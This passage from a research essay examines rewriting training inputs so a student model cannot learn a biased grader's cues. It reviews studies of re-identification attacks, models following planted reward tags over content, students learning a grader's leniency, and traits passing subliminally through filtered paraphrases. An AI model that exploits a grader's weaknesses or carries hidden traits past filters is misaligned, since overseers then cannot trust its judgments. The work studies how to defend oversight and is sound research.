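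Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also report a possible case of a strong reader undoing a weak rewriter's work. In one variant, they penalized the rewriter only when the 8B attacker guessed correctly, rather than whenever it guessed confidently. They write that this variant learned to disguise revealing details just enough to mislead the 8B attacker, but not GLM-5. On the harder texts, GLM-5 correctly guessed 43.0% of the attributes after the variant's second round of rewriting and 43.6% after the standard version's. After the third round, it guessed 39.5% for the variant and 37.7% for the standard version. Comparing the variant's second round with the standard version's third, 43.0% against 37.7%, therefore exaggerates the difference. The explanation is plausible and fits what Elazar and Goldberg saw, but a difference of 1.8 points in one round is very weak support for it.

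The most demanding test so far used attackers that could also search the web. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) used 53 real interview transcripts whose speakers an earlier attack had identified. GPT-4.1 and two open Qwen3.5 models rewrote the transcripts, and three newer or rival models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, tried to identify the speakers again. The attackers identified 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers when a standard tool had only redacted names and similar details, 10 to 12 after the guess-and-edit loop, and 0 to 7 after the paper's own method, AURA.

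Before AURA's rewriters changed any text, a model with web access listed the details in each transcript that could identify the speaker, beyond the usual ones such as age and location. For the Qwen versions, this model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The result is therefore better evidence of how well a weak rewriter can act on a stronger model's list than of what it can notice unaided.

Identifying a person is also much harder than guessing a two-way cue. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits. An attacker that narrows the field to 1,000 people has gained about 23 bits but still counts as a failure in this test. The original tone of an answer is a single bit, and a text can easily reveal it while keeping the author anonymous.

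### Does the student use what it can infer?

Like the source probes in the previous section, all of these attackers were trained to detect the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg's classifier showed that race was still present in the representation, but not that the sentiment predictions depended on it.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" stood next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. The training answers were always correct. At test time, Jia and Wu moved the high reward to a wrong option. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. The same models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly when there were no tags, so a test without tags would not have revealed that they relied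 on them. Training with the nonsense tag "Florp" instead of "Reward" was just as effective.

The models' dependence on the tag varied with its reliability. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, averaged over three training runs.

| How often the tag was right in training | Accuracy without tags | Follows a misplaced tag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.0% | 5.3% |
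| 100% | 86.0% | 94.6% |

On a multiple-choice version of a math dataset, most of the change in how often models followed the misplaced tag came when the training tag was highly reliable. Models followed the misplaced tag about half the time once the training tag had been right for roughly 86–94% of questions, depending on the model.

A tag that is right half the time is still informative when there are four options. The models mostly ignored it anyway, so training doesn't make a model use every feature that predicts the labels. This is probably because such a tag adds nothing for a model that can already answer from the content, whereas a perfectly reliable tag still helps with questions the model can't answer.

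A good rewrite should leave only unreliable traces of a cue, and these results suggest that a student may ignore them. But Jia and Wu's labels were all correct, so a model that knew the answers had nothing more to gain from the tag. With a biased grader, tone helps predict the marks even for a student that knows every answer, so training keeps rewarding the student for using it. The tag was also plainly visible, while a student would have to infer a rewritten cue from faint traces.

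One variant used a cue closer to style, a short descriptive elaboration on the correct option instead of a tag. When Jia and Wu moved the elaboration to a wrong option, Qwen3-8B chose that option 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model trained without elaborations.

They also varied how many training examples had tags. In one mixture, only 61 of 6,000 examples had them, always next to the correct option. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on questions with a misplaced tag was then 47.8%, compared with 81.5% for a model that had seen no tags. The figures come from different samples of questions and a single training run each, but the gap is large. If a rewriter leaves the tone visible in 1% of the training answers, the direct harm is small as long as the answers the student grades later are also rewritten. But if the student grades raw text, what it learned from that 1% could affect its judgment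 of every confident answer. The comparison is imperfect because the tag always marked the right option, while tone is a much less reliable guide to the marks.

Telling the models at test time to ignore the tag didn't help. Qwen3-8B still followed the misplaced tag on 97% of questions, and Gemma-2-9B followed it on all of them. Jia and Wu tried only one wording of the instruction, though.

### Do larger students copy more mistakes?

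Jia and Wu's models were all about the same size, so their experiments don't show whether a stronger student depends more on a cue. Burns and colleagues provide the best evidence on student size, and it goes against the argument. They found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though these students had more capacity to copy them and the researchers didn't stop training early to prevent it. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of other pretrained models, at least with limited data. Researchers who train one model to reproduce another's outputs have similarly reported that the copy often remains imperfect even when the student has ample capacity.

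There is a Bayesian argument for expecting more copying. Consider an ideal learner that knows which answers are right and is working out whether the grader errs at random or is lenient toward wrong answers that sound confident. With the grader from the example above, half of the answers confident and half of them right, each marked answer shifts the odds toward leniency by an average of 0.11 bits if the tone is visible. A learner that initially considers leniency a million times less likely than random error needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds, which takes about 190 answers. If a rewriter blurs every answer so that the tone can be guessed with only 75% accuracy, each answer contributes 0.025 bits and the learner needs about 800. With enough data, the learner will still come to believe in the leniency, however unlikely it seemed at first, provided that it considers the possibility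 at all and the text retains some trace of the tone.

These two lines of evidence are compatible, because Burns and colleagues made the student larger without giving it unlimited data. A larger student can answer more questions correctly, which favors learning the truth, but it can also represent more complicated rules about the supervisor, which favors copying. In their experiments the first effect was stronger. The supervisor was a small language model whose mistakes followed no pattern that the student was likely to predict in advance.

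As Burns and colleagues warned, a student may find human mistakes much easier to anticipate. If an ideal learner starts with odds of only 8 to 1 against leniency, it needs about 30 answers with the tone visible, or about 120 after the blurring rewrite. Real fine-tuning is much less efficient, so only the ratios between these numbers are informative. The ratios suggest that Burns and colleagues' result is least likely to hold for the supervisors that developers care about most.

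How the student behaves after it has learned the grader's leniency depends on how the leftover signal is distributed. The blurring rewrite keeps the student below the 80% threshold from the earlier example, so it can still mark the clear-cut answers correctly even when it has fully learned the grader's weakness. With the patchy rewriter that misses 19% of answers, the ideal learner needs slightly more answers to learn the leniency, about 1,000, but nothing then keeps it below the threshold.

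Learning to copy mistakes also doesn't erase information about the correct answers from the student's representation. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on a weak supervisor's labels, then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal representation using correct labels. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy on a selection of language tasks. The same kind of classifier reached 72% on the original model, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the representation. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. If the student turns out to have recovered the cue, a developer with some expert labels could use them to train a similar classifier.

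No published experiment appears to have tested the whole argument by rewriting the inputs in weak-to-strong training and varying the sizes of the student and the rewriter. Parts of the argument are well established: rewriters miss cues that other models can find, and models can come to depend heavily on a reliable cue. There is much less reason to believe that the danger grows steadily with the student's size. For a coarse cue such as tone, a small rewriter with the right training may notice nearly everything that a large student would.

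### Discarding text without looking for the cue

The argument also depends on the assumption that a rewriter must detect a cue to remove it. This is true of a rewriter that starts from the full text and edits out whatever looks suspicious. But a rewriter can instead keep only the few things the student needs. This removes the cue even if nobody has noticed it, and no student can then recover it from the input, however capable.

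One of Kim and colleagues' examples shows the difference. The comment "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here" suggests that its author lives in Japan. After five rounds of editing by GPT-4o, it became a remark that vending machines are sometimes built into structures, and the machines are still a clue. SEAL's fifth version was "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places", which could have come from anyone. SEAL's 8B model had removed nearly all of the content, so it didn't need to reason better than a stronger reader.

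Rewriters learn on their own to delete most of the text if their training allows it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh found that without a minimum length, their rewriter learned to produce very short, almost empty texts that leaked nothing. They had to require at least half the original number of words and a minimum score for preserved meaning. Deleting this much is a failure in anonymization, since people want to keep their stories, but it is acceptable to a developer hiding a grader's cue whenever the remaining text is enough to judge the answer.

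Reducing each answer to fixed fields lets the designer choose which information to keep. For the question about bread, a program could record only whether the answer says that bread lasts longer, less long or equally long in the fridge, and which of five standard reasons it gives. There are 15 possible records, so each can carry at most 3.9 bits of information in total, and most of that capacity is taken up by the claim itself. A free paraphrase of the same answer could take a vast number of forms, many of which could preserve a trace of the original tone.

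Empty fields can still reveal tone, for example if the program leaves a field blank whenever an answer is hedged. The test with confident and hedged pairs detects this easily, because the two records should be identical. But the same test can't show that a paraphraser has removed tone, because two free paraphrases will almost never match word for word. The developer then has to rely on probes, which may be weaker than the student.

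Fixed fields work only where the developer can say in advance what makes an answer right, as with factual questions, multiple-choice answers and math problems with a final result. They don't suit essays or long advice, where the reasons for a good mark could be almost anywhere in the text. Discarding most of an essay would remove the cue, but also much of what the student is supposed to judge.

For such texts the rewriter has to be selective, and the developer can narrow the capability gap by dividing the work as AURA does. A model as strong as the student reads the answers and lists whatever reveals their original tone or source, and the weaker, trusted rewriter makes the edits. Because of Elazar and Goldberg's result, the model that supplied the list should not judge whether the cue is gone, and the final probe should be a fresh copy of the student.

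## Can the rewriter introduce signals of its own?

A rewriter that removes one cue can add another. If it treats some kinds of answer differently from others, a side effect such as a change in length may come to predict the marks. The rewriter may also pass on its own traits to a student model trained on its text. Its ordinary habits of wording matter less. They may be as easy to detect as the chatbot styles that survive a paraphrase, but if one rewriter handles every answer, they appear in all of them and so can't predict the marks.

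### When the rewriter sees the marks

In the earlier worked example, the grader passes every right answer and 35% of the wrong ones. Once the tone is gone, a student that can judge the content learns to mark everything correctly. Suppose the developer sends the rewriter whole records, including the marks. The rewriter removes the tone but also shortens half of the failed answers and none of the passed ones.

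Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the 350 marked as passes all stay long, and so do 325 of the 650 marked as fails. A long wrong answer therefore has a 52% chance of being marked a pass, and the student learns to pass such answers. The table shows how the result depends on the share of failed answers that the rewriter shortens. New answers have no marks, so the last column assumes the rewriter leaves them all long.

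| Failed answers shortened | Chance that a long wrong answer has a pass | Student's error on the marked dataset | Student's error on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 52% | 34% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 17.5% | 50% |

If the rewriter shortens every failed answer, the student can predict the mark from length alone. It then matches every mark, even on held-out answers from the same dataset, so the developer sees a perfect score. But the student passes every new answer, because the rewriter hasn't shortened any of them.

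A developer can cause the same problem without showing the rewriter any marks, for example by using different prompts for passed and failed answers, or by processing them in separate batches and switching models in between.

### When the rewriter reacts to the text

A rewriter that receives only the answer can't add information about the grader's mistakes, but it can make a faint signal obvious. If it softens harsh claims or adds disclaimers to medical answers, the student can recognize those kinds of answers from the wording alone. This does harm if the grader's mistakes are concentrated in them. For example, a rewriter that shares the grader's mistaken belief about bread might shorten every answer that advises against the fridge, making that mistake easier for the student to learn.

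An experiment designed for another purpose provides some evidence that rewriters treat texts unevenly. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase neutral sentences and sentences that disparage dolphins or eagles. GPT-4o-mini then scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. About 86–87% of the neutral paraphrases passed, compared with 59% of those about dolphins and 42% of those about eagles. A second judge, with a different prompt for the disparaging text, would have accepted 36–51% of the rejected disparaging paraphrases, so part of the gap came from the filter rather than the rewriter.

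A gap of this size could ruin a dataset even if the rewriting itself were flawless. Suppose a filter kept 86% of the answers that the grader in the worked example passed and 42% of those it failed. The pass rate among the remaining wrong answers would rise from 35% to 52%, and the student would learn to pass them all.

Some distortions also get through the filter. When Gisler and colleagues told the paraphraser that it loved dolphins, it changed "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters" in one accepted paraphrase. They found such softening in about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they checked. A few other paraphrases began with "Sure!" or "Certainly!", and these openings would become a cue if they appeared more often with one kind of answer.

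### Checking for unequal treatment

The rewriting pipeline described earlier already hides the marks. It also sends failed rewrites back to the rewriter, since keeping the originals would leave the tone visible in those answers. The developer should also use the same model and prompt for every answer.

The developer can then compare the lengths, refusal rates and rejection rates of passed and failed answers. This comparison works best among answers that experts have found to be wrong, since right and wrong answers may differ in length for good reasons.

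A probe for the original cue can miss signals that the rewriter introduces. In the example where the rewriter shortens half of the failed answers, a probe for tone finds nothing, but length now carries 0.13 bits per answer about the grader's errors, slightly more than the 0.11 bits tone carried before the rewrite. The probe for the grader's errors described earlier would detect the length signal.

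### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, a language model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, filtered out any reference to owls, and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

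In papers on subliminal learning, the "teacher" is the model that writes the training text. A rewriter is a teacher in this sense, while the supervisor only provides the marks.

The experiment by Gisler and colleagues is the closest to rewriting. They instructed their teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and to let that love color its answers. The model paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and envelopes, with a separate instruction to preserve the meaning exactly. Besides the fidelity filter, a keyword filter removed any paraphrase with a word related to the animal, such as "ocean" or "swim" for dolphins. GPT-5-mini rechecked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

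The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases. They fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the instruction to love an animal, then asked both copies for their favorite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

| Animal and sentences | Student of the ordinary paraphraser | Student of the animal-loving paraphraser | Difference in points |
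|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated sentences | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 |
| Dolphin, disparaging sentences | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 |
| Eagle, unrelated sentences | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 |
| Eagle, disparaging sentences | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 |
| Owl, unrelated sentences | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant, unrelated sentences | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Wolf, unrelated sentences | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |

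The student's preference for dolphins grew almost as much when every sentence it learned from attacked dolphins. But the effect was weak or absent for three of the five animals, and an earlier version of the experiment found no effect for dogs or flies. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, so subtle differences in meaning may explain part of the effect.

This student learned to *write* the paraphrases, so training directly rewarded it for imitating the paraphraser. A student trained to predict a grader's marks only reads the rewritten text, and its training doesn't directly reward it for writing like the rewriter. The danger is therefore clearest when a developer fine-tunes a chatbot to produce the rewritten answers that got a pass. None of the experiments in this section tested a student trained only on marks.

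Selecting training examples can also transmit a trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with existing pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It keeps the pairs in which an instruction to love owls most increases a model's probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. A model trained to favor the preferred replies in those pairs then writes about owls more often. A biased model that checks rewrites could in principle pass on its bias in the same way, though an ordinary fidelity check would select far less strongly.

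### A proposed mechanism

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, replicated the paraphrase effect with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a preference for tigers. They also propose an explanation. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior. Blank and colleagues calculate the teacher's vector as

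$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

where $h$ is the model's activations, $x$ is an ordinary prompt, and $s$ is the instruction that comes before it, such as "You love cats."

In the researchers' main experiments, which used number sequences, fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to a model with no instruction produced numbers that did transmit it. More than half of the effect disappeared when they reset the student's activations along the direction it had learned, so a single vector accounts for much, but not all, of the transfer.

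According to this explanation, the vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but also slightly changes which numbers or words the teacher chooses, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the other changes. A student built from the same model can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

This could also explain why some animals transfer poorly. Across 16 animals, the more a vector shifted the model's stated preference when the researchers added it directly, the better the preference tended to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect and neither did the training. Outside researchers can't tell whether the same is true of owls and wolves in GPT-4.1 nano, because they can't inspect its activations.

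### How much does a different model family help?

If the changes are specific to one model, a student from another family should be much safer. Gisler and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, so their results can't confirm this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer between different models is possible but usually much weaker, at least for small models trained on numbers. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of the students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

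The gap between same-model and cross-model transfer mostly disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A rewriter normally produces only finished text, which appears to transfer less. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar difference within one model. A student partly learned a numerical skill from its teacher's probabilities on other text, but learned none of it from the text alone.

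Using text from a different model family does not prevent a model from picking up a visible style in training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano solve math problems in French and trained a small Qwen model on the solutions. The Qwen model answered English questions in French 5.5% of the time before training and an average of 75% of the time over the course of training. A chatbot trained on normalized answers will probably adopt the normalizer's style just as readily.

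### Does paraphrasing stop the transfer?

Paraphrasing transmits the trait in some of these experiments and is meant to block it in others. Knowing which text the researchers paraphrased makes the results easier to reconcile.

| Study | Text that changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gisler and colleagues | The biased model paraphrases sentences, and the student learns to write the paraphrases | The trait transfers for some animals |
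| Blank and colleagues | The biased model paraphrases a dataset of instructions and answers | The trait transfers |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The student's task prompts differ in wording from the teacher's | Transfer weakens |
| Yanagisawa and colleagues | The instructions around each math problem change, and the biased model's solutions stay as they were | The trait often still transfers |

According to a summary by Gisler and colleagues, results from Simon Schrodi and colleagues suggest that the trait depends partly on the student seeing the same prompt as the teacher. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested a defence based on this idea. They had GPT-5 write 5,184 versions of the sentences that tell the model how to format its reasoning and answer, and randomly assigned one to each training example. Many of their students still picked up the teacher's favorite animal. This is unsurprising if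 the signal is in the teacher's solutions, which the rewording did not change.

A style normalizer would instead change the solutions. None of the four studies had an unbiased model reword the biased model's output. Rewording might work well, because Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the signal in number sequences to the few places where teachers with different biases would have continued differently. A thorough rewording would replace many of the words at such places. But the student could instead pick up any traits the rewording model has.

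### Limiting drift during training

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a change to the training itself. Their method, *liminal training*, penalizes the student when its predictions move away from those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,\text{KL}(\text{original model}\,\|\,\text{student}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. Across five small models trained on math solutions from a teacher that favored a particular animal, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming that animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points. With the penalty, the increase was 0.9 points, and math accuracy improved almost as much on average (22 points instead of 23).

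Some failures don't show in the averages. Gemma's probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57% with ordinary fine-tuning and still reached 23% with the penalty, while Llama lost about 7 points of math accuracy. The penalty's timing also mattered. In the French experiment, applying it early kept French answers near their original 5.5%, but applying it only in the last pass left them at 39%.

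Other ways of limiting how much a student changes can instead increase the transfer of a teacher's preferences. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with a rank-1 adapter, which restricts the change to each weight matrix to a single direction. Penalizing the size of the weight changes also increased transfer, as did training on more distinct examples. With 500,000 sequences, even unrestricted students acquired a strong preference for cats.

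The two papers don't directly contradict each other. Feng and colleagues didn't test a penalty that starts strong and fades. They also reported each student at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, which is closer to a worst case. But one of the penalties that increased transfer in their experiments also keeps the student's predictions close to the original model's, so a developer can't assume that every such limit will help.

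These methods are easiest to check when the developer knows which trait to look for, but a rewriter's unwanted traits may be unknown. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for the change in weights that is most consistent across them. Their estimate points in the direction of $S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$, where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ is a matrix of how the changes vary between datasets. Exaggerating this change revealed the trait by making the model bring up the teacher's favorite animal in unrelated conversations. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss on the tasks.

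Egan and colleagues point out that the method always returns the most consistent change, whether or not it is a trait. For rewritten datasets, that change could be the rewriter's plain style. A simpler comparison is to train two students, each on text from a different, unrelated rewriter, and compare their answers to questions that have nothing to do with the task.

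## What useful information does rewriting destroy?

Rewriting to remove a cue can also make the student worse at judging the answers, because it can change a claim, drop a detail, or remove wording and layout that are themselves evidence. More careful checking can catch changed claims, and a lighter rewrite can keep more detail. Losing evidence is harder to avoid because the same words may be both the evidence and the cue.

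### Changed claims, missing details and lost evidence

| What the rewrite loses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The correct meaning | Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness. | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness. |
| Detail | Starch hardens faster in the cold, so bread goes stale sooner in the fridge. Freezing prevents this. | Bread keeps badly in the fridge. |
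| Hedging | There could be tiny pleural effusions. | Tiny pleural effusions are present. |
| Dialect | But I ain't doing no dishes. | But I'm not doing any dishes. |

A rewrite that changes the meaning of a text can give the student a wrong label. If the grader correctly passed an instruction to withhold a drug and the rewrite reverses it, the dataset now contains a dangerous instruction marked as a pass. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that language models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar.

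Rewriting can remove detail and still leave the cue in place. Khan and colleagues describe a long blog post that discusses an article, continues an earlier thread and asks for advice on the blog's design. Two older rewriting methods each reduced it to a single sentence, and a classifier could still identify the author from one of the two sentences.

Language models often remove hedges without being asked. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then used another model to compare how certain each version sounded. The paraphrases changed the certainty of 38–64% of the scientific sentences and 24–38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Many of the shifts were probably slight, since in the related task of rewriting findings as news, 44–75%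 of the outputs changed the certainty but only 4–16% changed it clearly.

Instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases only from 51% to 40%. Repeated rewriting made the problem worse for medical text, where Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. Running a guess-and-edit loop for many rounds may have the same effect.

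Lost hedges matter most when the student can't judge the content. In an earlier example, a model used a confident tone in 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, such a student can classify 70% of them correctly from tone alone. After a rewrite that removes the tone, the student's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

Dialect can also be a source of bias and useful evidence. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research by Maarten Sap and colleagues on tweets in African American English. Models trained on existing toxicity labels were up to twice as likely to call these tweets offensive. But when the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they called fewer tweets offensive. Rewriting the tweets in standard English would hide the dialect from a biased classifier, but it would also remove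 information that a reader needs to understand the tone.

Rewriting African American English as standard English can change the sentiment a model assigns to a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the sentiment labels that six open models gave to tweets in the dialect and to their standard English translations. The labels differed for 15–53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Imperfect translation may explain some of the differences, and the comparison doesn't show which label was right.

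Layout is usually safe to remove from prose, but not from code. This Python program adds up some prices and prints the total once:

```python
for price in prices:
    total += price
print(total)
```

Suppose a Python program has a loop that adds up prices, and its last line prints the total. If a rule strips the indentation, nobody can tell whether that line belongs after the loop or inside it, where it would print a running total after every price. A code formatter is a better way to make code look alike because it standardizes the spacing without changing what the program does.

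### Why similarity scores miss these losses

The usual vector check on a rewriter calculates the cosine similarity between the original text and the rewrite, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction. This score depends heavily on how many words changed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding that "may be available". Changing this phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave a higher similarity of 0.98.

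Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check of this kind from a working AI agent system. It accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 instructions with deliberately altered meanings, including the one about the study drug, which scored 0.96 against a cutoff of 0.60. Even the best cutoff, chosen using the test data, had a balanced accuracy of only 58%, where 50% is chance. The scores were least useful for detecting changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

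Reversing an instruction often takes one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly every word. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models distinguished them fairly well. But the best cutoff for separating them varied with the number of shared words, which a developer can't hold constant in practice. The test sets were small and came from one project, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

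This weakness is especially harmful when the rewrite is meant to hide style, because a similarity cutoff tends to reject thorough rewrites and accept those that keep most of the original wording, along with its cues.

### The correct-label comparison

A better test is to train two copies of the same student on correct labels, one with the original inputs and one with the rewritten inputs, and compare their accuracy. Neither copy has any of the grader's mistakes to learn, so a lower score for the second one shows what the rewrite cost. In the notation used earlier, with $T$ for the original text, $T'$ for the rewritten text and $Y$ for the true answer, the loss in usable information is

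$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(T' \to Y).$$

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how hard a dataset is for a given class of models by how much usable information it contains. The loss of usable information from rewriting is negative if the rewrite makes the task easier for those models.

To isolate the effect of the lost information, the developer should test each copy on the kind of text it trained on. Testing both copies on original text, as Li and colleagues did, suits a student that will read raw text after deployment, but it mixes the effect of missing information with the effect of an unfamiliar style.

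The test set has to be fairly large. If the two copies disagree on 10% of 1,000 test answers, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. Reading the answers that only the first copy got right can show whether the rewriter changed claims, dropped details or removed useful hedges. The same comparison can show whether a student neglects valid features after counterfactual training.

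Results for one task are a poor guide to results for another, so *Tau-Eval* (2025) measures the damage from anonymization separately on seven classification tasks, including toxicity, fake news and inference. Correct labels are easiest to get for easy questions, where a student can manage without hedges, so the comparison may understate the loss on the hard questions that developers care about. It can also overstate the loss if confident answers are right more often in this dataset than elsewhere, because part of the lost accuracy then came from a shortcut that would have failed later.

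### Evidence from machine translation

In a similar test, translation researchers rewrite a text, translate it with an unchanged system and compare the result with a human translation. Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether rewriting helps, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of rewrite.

Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 21 rewriting methods on English text. The table shows translation quality on xCOMET, an automatic metric where higher scores are better.

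| Target language | Original text | Simplified | Paraphrased by Dipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.838 |
| Russian | 0.868 | 0.891 | 0.821 |
| Chinese | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.722 |

Simplifying the text helped a little, but paraphrasing it with Dipper hurt a lot. Both made the text easier to translate, but the paraphrases moved further from the original meaning. Across all the methods, rewrites that were easier to translate tended to preserve less of the meaning, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.66. The best results came from choosing the original or the rewrite for each sentence, using an estimate of translation quality that needs no human translation. This raised the three scores to 0.922, 0.899 and 0.819, and used a rewrite for 70–78% of the sentences.

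*Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger rewriter, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, and six translation systems. Paraphrasing lowered the xCOMET score for all six systems. A second measure worsened for five and a third for three. In one example, the paraphraser dropped an article's mocking image of a politician as a "diaper king" and added that the scene had "a whimsical touch".

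Simplification again did better than paraphrasing. With the same large rewriter, it raised xCOMET scores for four systems but lowered them for the two that translated best without rewriting. Perhaps stronger systems can already handle complex sentences, so simplifying mostly removes nuance they could have translated. If so, a highly capable student would also gain less from simplified text, though six systems are too few to establish a trend.

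Lyu and colleagues then trained a 4B-parameter rewriter, rewarding it for rewrites that led to better translations. Its rewrites improved xCOMET scores for all six systems and stayed much closer to the original wording than those of the prompted 235B model. A developer could train a rewriter for a student in a similar way, with one reward for accuracy on correct labels and another for hiding the cue.

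### Losing a writer's voice

Some tasks depend on the style that a rewriter removes. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 reword a tweet for each of 250 Twitter users, using the user's earlier tweets as a guide. Two AI judges then compared Claude's version with a human-written one and chose Claude's as the better fit for the user 49.7% of the time.

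Next, Claude rewrote the earlier tweets in formal prose, without slang, cultural references or personal details, and used this neutral rewrite as its guide. The judges now chose Claude's version only 13.0% of the time. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 57% to 4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 43% to 22%. Fifteen people also made one such comparison for each kind of guide. Five preferred the model's reply when its guide was the original conversation, and none did when its guide was the neutral rewrite.

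The same two judges had decided that 94.8% of the neutral histories kept the meaning of the originals, even though Claude had instructions to remove names, places and family circumstances. A rewrite can therefore lose details even when judges decide that it kept the original's meaning.

Losing the writer's voice would hardly affect a student model that checks facts, but it would matter for one that learns to write for particular people or to judge which reply suits them.

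### When the cue and the answer share the same words

Sometimes no rewriter can remove the cue without changing the answer. Suppose the question is what a study showed about a drug, and the study found only weak evidence that the drug works. A rewriter that removes every expression of doubt turns the right answer, "The drug may work", into the wrong one, "The drug works", so no student can tell them apart.

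This is an extreme case of the floor described earlier, which is the information that the true answer gives about the tone. Tone and truth match exactly in these answers, so if the dataset has equal numbers of right and wrong ones, the floor is one bit, which is all the information about tone there is. Even a student that judges only 90% of these answers correctly needs at least 0.53 bits of information about their tone.

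It may be better to keep the cue in such cases. On questions like the one about the drug, the grader who passes every right answer and 60% of the wrong confident ones would pass all the hedged answers and 60% of the confident ones. A student with a cutoff between 60% and 100% would therefore judge all of them correctly. As before, no cutoff works for the grader who also fails 60% of the right hedged answers, so the developer would need trusted labels for these questions.

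### Choosing a point on the trade-off curve

Most datasets fall between these extremes, so a developer has to decide how much useful information to give up. It helps to plot each candidate rewriter with leftover signal on the horizontal axis and the student's accuracy after training on correct labels on the vertical axis. The probe that measures leftover signal is a fresh copy of the student. The unchanged text is usually at the top right, and an empty text would be at the bottom left. If one rewriter leaves less signal than another and gives higher accuracy, the developer can discard the other. The remaining points form the trade-off curve.

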